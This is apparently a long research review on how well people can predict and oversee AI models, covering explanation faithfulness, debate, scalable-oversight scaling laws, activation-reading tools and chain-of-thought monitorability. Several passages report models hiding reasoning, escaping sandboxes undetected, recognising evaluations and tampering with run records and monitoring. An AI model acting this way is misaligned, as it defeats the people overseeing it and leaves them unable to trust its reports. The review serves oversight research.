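In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, and explained that Morocco is mostly Muslim and people there don't often eat pork. A reader who believed this explanation would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is also hard to find in Casablanca, but when asked, it said no. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it still gave readers the wrong idea of how the model would behave.

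To test this on a larger scale, Chen and colleagues had AI models write ten related questions, or counterfactuals, for each explanation. Crowdworkers who had passed an exam then judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied. Precision is the share of these predictions that matched the model's real answers. On yes-or-no questions that required several steps of reasoning from general knowledge, precision was 81% to 84% for GPT-4 and about 77% for GPT-3.5. It was similar whether the model wrote the explanation before or after its answer.

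These figures are above the 50% that random guessing would score, but they leave out the roughly 41% of questions on which the explanation implied nothing. Chen and colleagues also had no group predicting without explanations, so their results don't show how much the explanations helped. Their more informative finding is that people's ratings of how good an explanation seemed had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.02). If the wholesaler's manager finds the memo's reasoning convincing, that is hardly any evidence of what the model would have recommended if the facts had been slightly different.

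Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, made the missing comparison between predictions with and without explanations, using 28 volunteers and, again, GPT-4 and yes-or-no questions. Without explanations, the volunteers predicted 61.4% of the model's answers correctly. With explanations they predicted 63.4%, or about 14 more out of 700, which could easily be luck, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

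The type of follow-up question affected volunteers' accuracy far more than the explanation did. With explanations available, they got 84% right when the follow-up only changed a word like "all" to "some", but 40%, worse than chance, when it reversed something the original question took for granted. They did well when the explanation stated a rule that clearly covered the new case and struggled when the follow-up changed a condition the explanation hadn't mentioned. Some dropped a correct guess because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

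A much larger study is more encouraging, although its predictors were AI models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. A model might read a short description of a patient, say whether the patient has heart disease, and explain why. Five other models then predicted its answer for a second patient who differed in one or two respects. Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

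gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors' accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, for example, the gain is 8/30, or about 27%. The actual gains were 11% to 37%, from accuracy improvements of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Models' explanations of their own answers also helped predictors more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own criteria that an outside observer lacks.

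However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

The gains may not extend to less structured tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) examined models' unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, which a memo about suppliers resembles more than it does a yes-or-no diagnosis. The models' ordinary explanations did not help any of five AI predictors. Training the models to explain themselves better helped the weak predictors but made the strong ones worse, because the new explanations included confident claims about which changes would alter the behaviour, and these claims were often wrong.

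It is also unclear how well AI predictors stand in for people. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human predictors about as often as the humans agreed with one another. But in Hong and Roth's study, an AI judge matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time. Explanations improved accuracy by about 15 percentage points for a strong AI judge and 30 for a weak one, compared with two points for people. The AI judges first had to decide whether they could infer an answer, so some of their gain may have come from being more willing to guess. Until someone repeats Mayne and colleagues' experiment with people, its results are best read as an estimate of what a patient, attentive reader could learn from the explanations.

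### What people conclude from a model's record

The manager might ignore the explanation and judge the model by its past successes. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such judgments. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, respondents did not change their estimate. This is reasonable, since a correct answer about a sitcom isn't evidence that a model can do arithmetic.

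Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, to imitate these judgments, and compared the resulting beliefs with the actual performance of eight AI models. Their score rises with confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and it gives wrong answers more weight when the user is more cautious. GPT-4 matched people's beliefs best of the eight for a user willing to rely on a model at anything above 50% confidence, with a score of 0.569, but worst for a user who insists on 99%, with 0.379.

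Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. But the evidence for a difference between models is weak, because the best score at 99% was only 0.392, from Alpaca, a much less capable model. At that threshold the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. Alpaca's score and GPT-4's both mean that people gave the model, on average, a bit more than a 60% chance of getting those questions right. So people were poor at spotting any of the models' failures, and GPT-4's were no easier to spot than Alpaca's. Many of the question pairs were unrelated, so people often had little basis for a prediction.

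Their theoretical point is stronger. Uneven skills are dangerous for the manager because people choose what to use a model for. A model can be at least as good as another on every question and still do worse in use. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user notices and gives it nothing else. A second model can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the single-variable kind, which students learn first. Its user sees it solve the advanced problems, assumes it can do the easier ones, and gets wrong answers.

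Experience with a model doesn't necessarily correct such mistakes. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), 162 people each worked with one of six models on three tasks, after reading a web page that described the model accurately, oversold it or undersold it. The quality of their work depended on the model's real ability. But whether the model met their expectations and how confident they had felt working with it predicted how their opinion of it changed, while how well they did on the tasks did not. Three tasks give people only brief experience with a model, though many purchasing decisions are based on less.

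### Teaching people where a model fails

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, had more success by teaching people a model's weaknesses directly. Twenty participants decided whether they would use GPT-3.5 to answer each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then studied descriptions of what the model was good and bad at, and judged the same questions again. Eighteen got better at anticipating its errors, and the average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations.

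The study was small, and it had no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the questions twice. Most participants were doctoral students in language technology or their friends, because a pilot with paid crowdworkers had gone badly. Participants also overapplied what they had learned. Their accuracy fell from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they matched these questions to warnings about something else.

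An earlier study had taught people in the same way and found that they and the model together answered no more questions correctly. Stringham and colleagues point out that answering correctly with a model is a different skill from predicting when it will be wrong. A person may know that the model is likely to be wrong without knowing the right answer. That knowledge would still be valuable to the manager, because it would be a reason to call the auditors.

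Another of their results suggests that people will find it harder to learn the failures of better models. They searched a large set of school mathematics problems for types that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A better model will naturally have fewer types above any fixed error rate. But this also means that most of its remaining errors are in areas where it is usually right, so people can't predict them from a simple rule about subject matter. The problem then resembles that of the system that reports the majority except when twenty particular bits are all ones.

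Software can detect some warning signs that people miss. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes simple classifiers, called probes, that read a model's internal state just before it starts answering a mathematics or coding problem and can predict whether it will succeed. The paper also shows that what is difficult for a model differs systematically from what people consider difficult, which helps explain why people's intuitions about its failures are poor. Training a probe requires many problems with known answers, but the wholesaler has no stock of past supplier decisions labelled right or wrong.

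### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In these studies, people tried to predict models whose knowledge often did not exceed their own. Chess allows a harder test, because machines have played better than any human for decades. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach top players some of what AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, had learned about chess by playing itself, without studying human games.

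The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal numbers that accompanied particular plans, and treated each pattern as a concept. They kept only concepts that contained information missing from human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. For each concept, they then picked chess positions where that concept determined AlphaZero's move.

Four grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They first chose moves in some positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions, and finally chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it was the one AlphaZero would play. The following counts match the percentages Schut and colleagues report, assuming each player's positions were divided equally among the three stages.

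| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct moves out of 52 to 24. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to the natural square. The pawn move looked harmless but weakened the enemy king's shelter, which made a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea clever after seeing it. This grandmaster had found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four positions for this concept, and found two of the four in the new set.

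Eleven extra moves by four people is limited evidence. There was no comparison group, and the new positions may have been easier. Some of the improvement might also reflect a better feel for AlphaZero's general style rather than new concepts. On the other hand, the scoring was strict, since players sometimes discussed AlphaZero's move in their comments but got no credit because they chose another. The teaching failed for at least one concept, which involved valuing space over material. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in an early position missed it in a later one. The researchers had also selected concepts for being teachable, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people are unable to learn.

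*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) calls the AlphaZero concepts "alien, but learnable" and argues that people need new words for ideas like these. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, are more pessimistic. They argue that language models may use distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept, though they acknowledge that whether trained models do this is an open question. Even if they are right, researchers could still find such a distinction inside a model, detect when it is active and measure what happens when they alter it. People might then be able to predict its effects but not explain what it means.

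The chess study's main limit for this forecast is that both sides can see the whole board. AlphaZero plays better and calculates faster than the grandmaster, but it doesn't rely on documents the grandmaster has no time to read. The experiment therefore shows that a few well-chosen examples can narrow a gap in skill. A pattern spread over four hundred invoices might be harder to teach because no single example contains it.

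Research on Go comes a little closer to that problem. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026 and measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on one another. Players can treat each local fight separately when the dependence is weak, as with the parts of Simon's nearly decomposable systems, but when it is strong, one stone can change the prospects of several groups at once.

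By this measure, the dependence in professional play was fairly steady until 2007, then rose, peaked in the years after AlphaGo's 2016 victory and stayed high. Professionals now choose more entangled positions than their predecessors, which suggests that practice can increase the number of relations an expert can handle. AI may have taught them to play this way, though the rise began eight years before AlphaGo. Professionals still make more mistakes as unsettled fights accumulate, while engines seem to keep their error rates low.

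### Judges with AI assistants

In debate, a much-studied form of help from AI, two models argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge decides between them. In 2024 the AI researcher Akbir Khan and colleagues ran debates about short stories that the debaters had read and the judges had not. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help.

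This is close to the wholesaler's situation, where one side has read the documents and the other hasn't. Judges who never read the text still got most answers right, because the debaters showed them the relevant passages. However, the stories were only a few thousand words long, and each question had a definite answer in the text, unlike "Which supplier should we drop?"

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked how such oversight holds up as the gap in ability grows. They set up contests between an overseer, which they call the Guard, and a more capable model trying to defeat it, which they call Houdini. Every model played both roles, and the researchers gave it an Elo rating for each. The Guard's chance of winning is

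1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400)).

They then plotted these ratings against a measure of general ability based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. From this they could see whether greater general ability helped the Guard or Houdini more in each game.

Engels and colleagues next calculated how well a chain of overseers would do. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which, once trusted, oversees a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the most capable system. Every step has to succeed, so their probabilities multiply. Each added step narrows the capability gaps but adds another chance of failure. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds 59% of the time. They chose the best number of steps for each game and calculated the chance of success when the final system was 400 Elo points above the first overseer.

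| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

These odds are poor for anyone relying on oversight, and they get worse with larger gaps. But they come from fitted curves, and nobody has run the chains. The games also only roughly resemble real oversight. In Wargames, another AI model narrates the story and decides whether the escape succeeded. In Backdoor Code, the hidden faults were often obvious to humans. More capable models won more often mainly because their faulty programs worked as intended, and those programs were no harder to detect.

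The fivefold difference between debate and Wargames at the same gap is probably the most useful result. In the main debate experiments, more capable judges performed better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. Whether oversight works therefore depends on the rules of the exchange, which can favour the overseer, as well as on the size of the gap. All the overseers were AI models and the gap was in general ability, so the experiments didn't directly test a person facing a model with a longer context.

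### Reading a model's internal states

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model between its input and its output. A new kind of interpretability tool might let a manager skip both the records and the model's own explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced this tool, the natural language autoencoder, in 2026, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how it works. The tool takes an activation, a list of numbers recording the model's internal state at one moment. One adapted copy of the model turns those numbers into a description in English, and a second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The closer the reconstruction, the more information the description must have kept.

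This check needs no human labels and scores every description. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) points out that the score only shows that the second copy could rebuild the numbers from the description, not that each claim in it is true. In tests on a released tool for a small Qwen model, descriptions seem to have passed by conveying the gist, which leaves room for false details. Those details could be decisive for the manager. For example, a description might correctly say that the model was comparing suppliers on reliability but name the wrong supplier.

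*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether monitors reading the English descriptions could tell truth from falsehood, using two models with 7 and 12 billion parameters. The monitors could identify which conversation a description came from, but they could barely distinguish a true account of that conversation from well-written false ones. A monitor that read the conversation itself almost always could. The paper also tested whether monitors could tell that a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer. A simple probe found this information in the activation, but monitors reading the description recovered little of it.

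Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that as training continues, descriptions of a model's activations become more useful for predicting its behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. A different training method kept the improvement in prediction and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the tools on tasks an auditor might care about, including bringing out knowledge a model had not revealed, detecting that a hint had misled it, and catching it when it made something up without saying so. Performance on every test improved early in training, but some results got worse with longer training. They also extended the tools to combine information from several points in a text. This reduced the number of false claims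 and made the tools more effective on long transcripts, where people most need the help.

These tools are less than a year old and improving quickly. So far they seem more useful for deciding where to look than for establishing what a model did. A probe's makers choose one narrow question in advance and can test the probe's answers against known cases, whereas readers of a fluent paragraph can't easily tell which of its many claims anyone has tested.

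### Who models the helper?

One objection to all these aids is that each needs checking too, and so does whatever checks it. The experiments suggest that this regress is a serious problem for some kinds of aid and fairly harmless for others.

Relying on a helper that people don't understand is harmless when they can score it against something they already know. For example, people can test whether a model's explanations help by comparing predictions made with and without them to what the model actually does. *Would this change your answer?* used this method and found that its trained explanations misled strong predictors. The person running such a test relies on the model's observed answers, so they don't need another helper to check the first.

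The regress is a serious problem when the helper is checked only by another part of the same system. Natural language autoencoders use two copies of one model that train together, and their descriptions can contain false claims even when the reconstruction score is high. Researchers discovered this through a check outside the system, by comparing the descriptions with the original conversations. This check takes longer as contexts grow, because someone has to read them. A second AI system could do the reading and report the passages that contradict the description, and the manager could look up those passages in a few minutes. The manager would still miss anything the second system overlooked, but that is a smaller risk than having to trust its conclusion without checking.

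The harder cases are decisions whose outcome nobody will learn in time. If the wholesaler drops its second-largest supplier, it will never see what would have happened if it had kept that supplier. The manager can then judge a helper only by its record on other questions, and Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that people don't generalise from such records very well. A helper might also behave differently when it recognises a test. Using helpers to check other helpers therefore can't provide certainty, as the regress objection holds, but people can still be better off with help than without it. The judges in Khan and colleagues' debates were right 88% of the time, even though the question of who would check the debaters was unsettled.

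### Testing the effect of context length

None of the human studies described here tests the forecast directly, because none varied how much the model had read. Chen and colleagues, Hong and Roth, and Vafa and colleagues used short questions. Stringham and colleagues used multiple-choice items, and Schut and colleagues used single chess positions. These studies show that people are often bad at predicting models even when they can read the model's entire input in under a minute, so a lack of reading time doesn't explain those failures.

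A direct test would be fairly easy to run. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) divides each input into a context and a question, then changes only the question. An experimenter could instead keep the question the same and give the model a thousand, ten thousand, a hundred thousand or a million tokens of records. Participants would see the model's answer, learn of one change to the records, and predict whether the answer would change. All would have the same time, and half would have search tools and an AI assistant.

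The experiment would need two versions to separate the effect of the amount of text from the effect of having to combine evidence. The first would mix a few relevant pages with more and more irrelevant ones. The second would spread the relevant evidence over more and more documents. If accuracy fell in the first version only for people without tools, the problem would be reading time, which tools would fix. If accuracy fell in the second version even for people with good tools, that would be strong evidence for the limits premise. The experimenter should also run the model several times on each input, because models become less reliable on long inputs, and nobody could predict a model that gave a different answer each time, however much they could hold in mind.

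## Observations of AI reasoning, proofs and code in actual use

Until someone runs such an experiment, the nearest evidence comes from people who already have to follow what AI systems do. Safety teams read the reasoning that models write before they answer, mathematicians read proofs that models found, and programmers review code that models wrote. All of them have more text than they can read. But they have trouble following it for different reasons, and more reading time would help some much more than others.

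### Why visible reasoning is worth reading

A typical language model passes each token through its layers once. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than the layers can provide, the model has to write a token and run through the layers again with that token as added input. On a hard problem, the written steps are therefore part of the calculation. If the wholesaler's model has to set three years of credit notes against the invoices and then compare forty suppliers, some of the subtotals will probably appear in its reasoning, where the manager can check them.

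The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studies how well people can follow AI systems, which it calls monitorability. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) defines it more narrowly as a monitor's ability to predict a specified property of an agent's actions, which is very close to modelling a system well enough to answer one question about it. The monitor is typically another AI model, presumably because no company could hire enough people to read everything its agents write.

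*Monitoring Monitorability* notes that reading models' reasoning has already helped developers catch reward hacking, in which a model in training finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. METR measured the benefit in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), where an agent tried to complete a secret side task and a monitor tried to catch it. When the agent was GPT-5, letting the monitor see its reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, or because monitors caught it very often without seeing any reasoning.

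When monitors saw only the agent's actions, the agent's chance of evading detection seemed to depend on the ratio of its time horizon to the monitor's. That ratio reflects a gap in ability and is weak evidence of how much text either model could hold in context.

### How the text and the process come apart

A model can solve an easy problem within its layers, without writing out its reasoning. Any reasoning it does write may be accurate, but the answer doesn't depend on its accuracy. As models improve, they can solve more problems without written reasoning.

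Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, the text may omit what an overseer most wants to know. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* distinguishes what steps a model took from why it gave its answer. Suppose the manager's request mentioned in passing that the second-largest supplier had been rude on the phone. The model might need to write out all its sums, so the manager could follow every step of the cost comparison, but the remark could still have influenced which costs the model chose to compare. The model can take the remark into account without calculating anything, so it has no need to write the remark down.

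The words themselves can also stop making sense. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads models' reasoning for a living. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026) reports his finding that a few words, including "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade", became far more common in the reasoning as training went on. Schoen estimates that these words had roughly their English meaning about a third of the time and were otherwise too vague to interpret. This is one reader's estimate, but few people have read as much of this material. In one case, "disclaimer illusions" appeared in the middle of a mathematics problem, and the model then continued with the mathematics. The phrase is only two words long, so a second reader with more time would presumably be just as puzzled by it.

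Schoen's explanation is that nothing in training pushes the reasoning towards standard English. Other pressures push it to be less informative. *Monitoring Monitorability* mentions length penalties, which encourage a model to compress its reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several more, including training a model against a monitor and accidentally letting its reasoning affect its reward. A model penalized for what its reasoning reveals can learn to reveal less without behaving any better.

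Chain-of-thought monitoring can fail in many ways, so *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats success as requiring a chain of five conditions, the last of which is that the monitor catches the harm. The paper proposes an indicator for each condition, so that when several indicators get worse at once, developers can look for the earliest condition that failed.

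### What changed during 2026

In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at controlling what their reasoning contained. OpenAI found this reassuring, since a model that can't control its reasoning will struggle to hide anything in it. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change, and warned that it could erode.

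By December the evidence was much less reassuring. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes AISI's tests of how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the hardest problems solved by any previously tested model. Both times are estimates of difficulty, but a nearly sevenfold increase is large even if they are somewhat off. A model may now be able to solve a 40-minute problem without writing any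 reasoning for a monitor to read.

AISI also told models to keep particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had trouble sustaining it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. So more text sometimes makes a model easier to follow, as long as someone or something reads it. AISI has no figures on how often models do anything similar in normal use without being told to.

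In another test, AISI had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These percentages exclude runs in which a model refused to try, which made up 64% of all Mythos 5.2 runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16 of every 100 runs there ended in an unnoticed escape. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

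The tests are getting harder to interpret. In 96% of runs of one pre-deployment test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether someone was evaluating it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, a problem that Horvitz and West had worried about.

Some of the evidence from real work is more encouraging. OpenAI reported that agents running on GPT-6 Astra had tried to tamper with records of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of internal work. But their reasoning was transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with it. However, people are much more likely to discover misbehaviour that a model wrote down.

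### Why models need to write less

A November study by OpenAI researchers, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), looked for the causes using two rough substitutes for monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it can control what it writes. The researchers found that reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models can improve a model's control over its writing. Reasoning without writing improved with some changes to the architecture and with lower perplexity.

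Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before developers train it to be an assistant. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … to the N tokens that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Lower perplexity might go with more unwritten reasoning because, to give a high probability to "408" after "17 × 24 =", a model has to do the multiplication before it writes anything.

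Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and calls on all leading companies to publish evidence on it from their own models.

The timing roughly fits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's published perplexity figures differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, but improve hugely from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. If unwritten reasoning follows perplexity, it should have improved slowly until late 2025 and quickly since. However, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had only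 a small amount of text to measure on.

A popular alternative explanation is the architecture. According to press reports, GPT-6 Astra is a looped model, in which each token passes through the same layers several times, allowing more calculation per written word. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) considers whether this hides the model's reasoning. As summarised in 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a Chinese translation of the essay, Raschka thinks that better models write out less reasoning because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. One model in OpenAI's previous family used 80% more tokens than another to reach a similar score, and nobody called the more concise one less interpretable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said that the depth of calculation in current leading models, including Astra,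 is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

Raschka is probably right that short reasoning can be innocent. But an overseer still can't see the steps a model did in its layers, whether it did them correctly or not.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) provides some direct evidence on whether the length of a model's reasoning affects its monitorability. It doubled the number of loops in two small models from four to eight and made 32 comparisons across eight tasks and two stress tests. Changes in reasoning length had no significant correlation with changes in monitorability (0.25 and 0.17 in two analyses). With only 32 comparisons, a correlation would have to reach about 0.35 to be significant, so a weak link is still possible, but a strong one looks unlikely, at least in these models.

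Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes extra training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the output before reading the reasoning minus the uncertainty left afterwards. If a memo could equally well name any of eight suppliers, the uncertainty is 3 bits. If the reasoning narrows the choice to two, 1 bit is left, so it supplied 2 bits. The method doesn't train against any particular monitor, so the model has no monitor to learn to fool. It made reasoning more monitorable in all three test models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor.

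However, the measure doesn't test whether the reasoning explains the answer. A model that began its reasoning with "I'll name the second-largest supplier" would supply all 3 bits without giving a reason. But Bakker and Anwar found that monitors got better at predicting unsafe responses, so the training seems to do more than encourage such announcements. Nobody has yet shown that the training works on a leading commercial model.

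These observations concern hidden reasoning, which is a different obstacle from long context. The wholesaler's records are ordinary text that ten colleagues could read in a day. If the model never wrote down a step of its reasoning, more readers or a better memory wouldn't help anyone find it. They would need tools that read the model's internal states, and so far those tools are better at suggesting where to look. Hidden reasoning would be a problem even in a model with a two-page context window. It therefore supports the forecast's conclusion that people may lose track of what AI systems are doing, but gives almost no support to the forecast's reason, which is that the systems will hold too much in context.

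### What a proof checker establishes

In mathematics, by contrast, a proof has to have all its steps on the page. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results by one of a small set of fixed rules. The core program that applies these rules is small enough for people to inspect, and it works the same way however long the proof is. A mathematician who trusts that program can accept a proof that no person has read.

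The checker establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement is the one people care about. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than two is a perfect square, because no such numbers exist. A long technical theorem can have the same fault if nothing could satisfy all its conditions. Definitions can also cause surprises. Lean's main mathematical library sets 1 divided by 0 equal to 0 to give division a value in every case, so a formula may mean something odd when it divides by zero.

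These are reasons to read the statement and its definitions carefully, which usually takes far less time than reading the proof. A mathematician can examine two pages and leave four hundred to the machine, but the wholesaler's manager has no similarly short text that would settle whether to drop the supplier.

A checker also doesn't show *why* a result is true. The sum of the first n odd numbers is n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. This holds for n = 1. Suppose it holds for some n. The next odd number is 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so it holds for n + 1 as well. That proof is complete and is enough for a checker to verify the result. But many people only feel they understand it when they picture a square of tiles and see that adding the next odd number of tiles as an L-shaped border makes the next larger square. The picture also suggests what to try next, such as building up a cube.

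### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and the Aaronson–Ambainis proof

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, that solve or make progress on 372 mathematical problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Someone has to check the other 400 or so in some other way.

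Volume is clearly an obstacle. If a specialist needs two weeks to understand one manuscript properly, one person would need almost 28 years for all 722, and a hundred people would need about 14 weeks. The hundred would have to come from the right fields and drop their own work, but money and organisation can solve that kind of problem. The papers are also separate, so nobody needs to hold them all in mind.

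A proof from early November shows that people can understand AI-generated mathematics at a high level. A startup called Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computing. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

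The theorem is about polynomials in n variables, each equal to +1 or −1, whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a variable measures how much the value changes, on average, when that variable flips. If the polynomial has degree d and its variance over random inputs is at least ε, then at least one variable has an influence of at least

(ε/d)ᶜ,

where c is a fixed positive constant. The number of variables doesn't appear in this bound, so even with a billion of them, one must make a noticeable difference.

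This matters for quantum computers because the probability that one answers "yes" after T reads of its input is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can read the most influential variable, then the most influential of those left, and so on, until it can estimate the quantum computer's answer for most inputs. For yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer therefore can't get by with exponentially fewer reads. (Parity, where every bit matters equally, is no exception, since a quantum computer has to make about n/2 reads to find it.)

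An AI system found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, and Lean verified it. Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had also gone through the proof and understood it. That took them weeks at most.

But this proof had advantages that most of the 722 manuscripts lack. Experts had wanted the answer for years, knew which approaches had failed, and had strong reasons to read the proof right away. The manuscripts that nobody has studied might be just as easy to understand, or they might be harder, which could be part of why people have left them alone. Comparing one famous proof with many mostly obscure ones can't show which is true.

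### Verified results and understood results

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) distinguish between verifying a finding and understanding it. A finding is verified if someone has checked that it is correct by a method the field accepts, such as replication or a proof checker. It is understood if members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it, and can carry on the work without a particular AI system. They point out that someone can check every step of a proof and be sure of the result without learning why it is true, which they compare to taking a reliable source's word for it.

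Heidari and Mohseni hold that a group can understand something that no single member fully grasps, as long as the understanding is spread across people who can check and challenge it. This standard is much easier to meet than the one in the forecast's limits premise, which is about one person trying to keep everything in mind.

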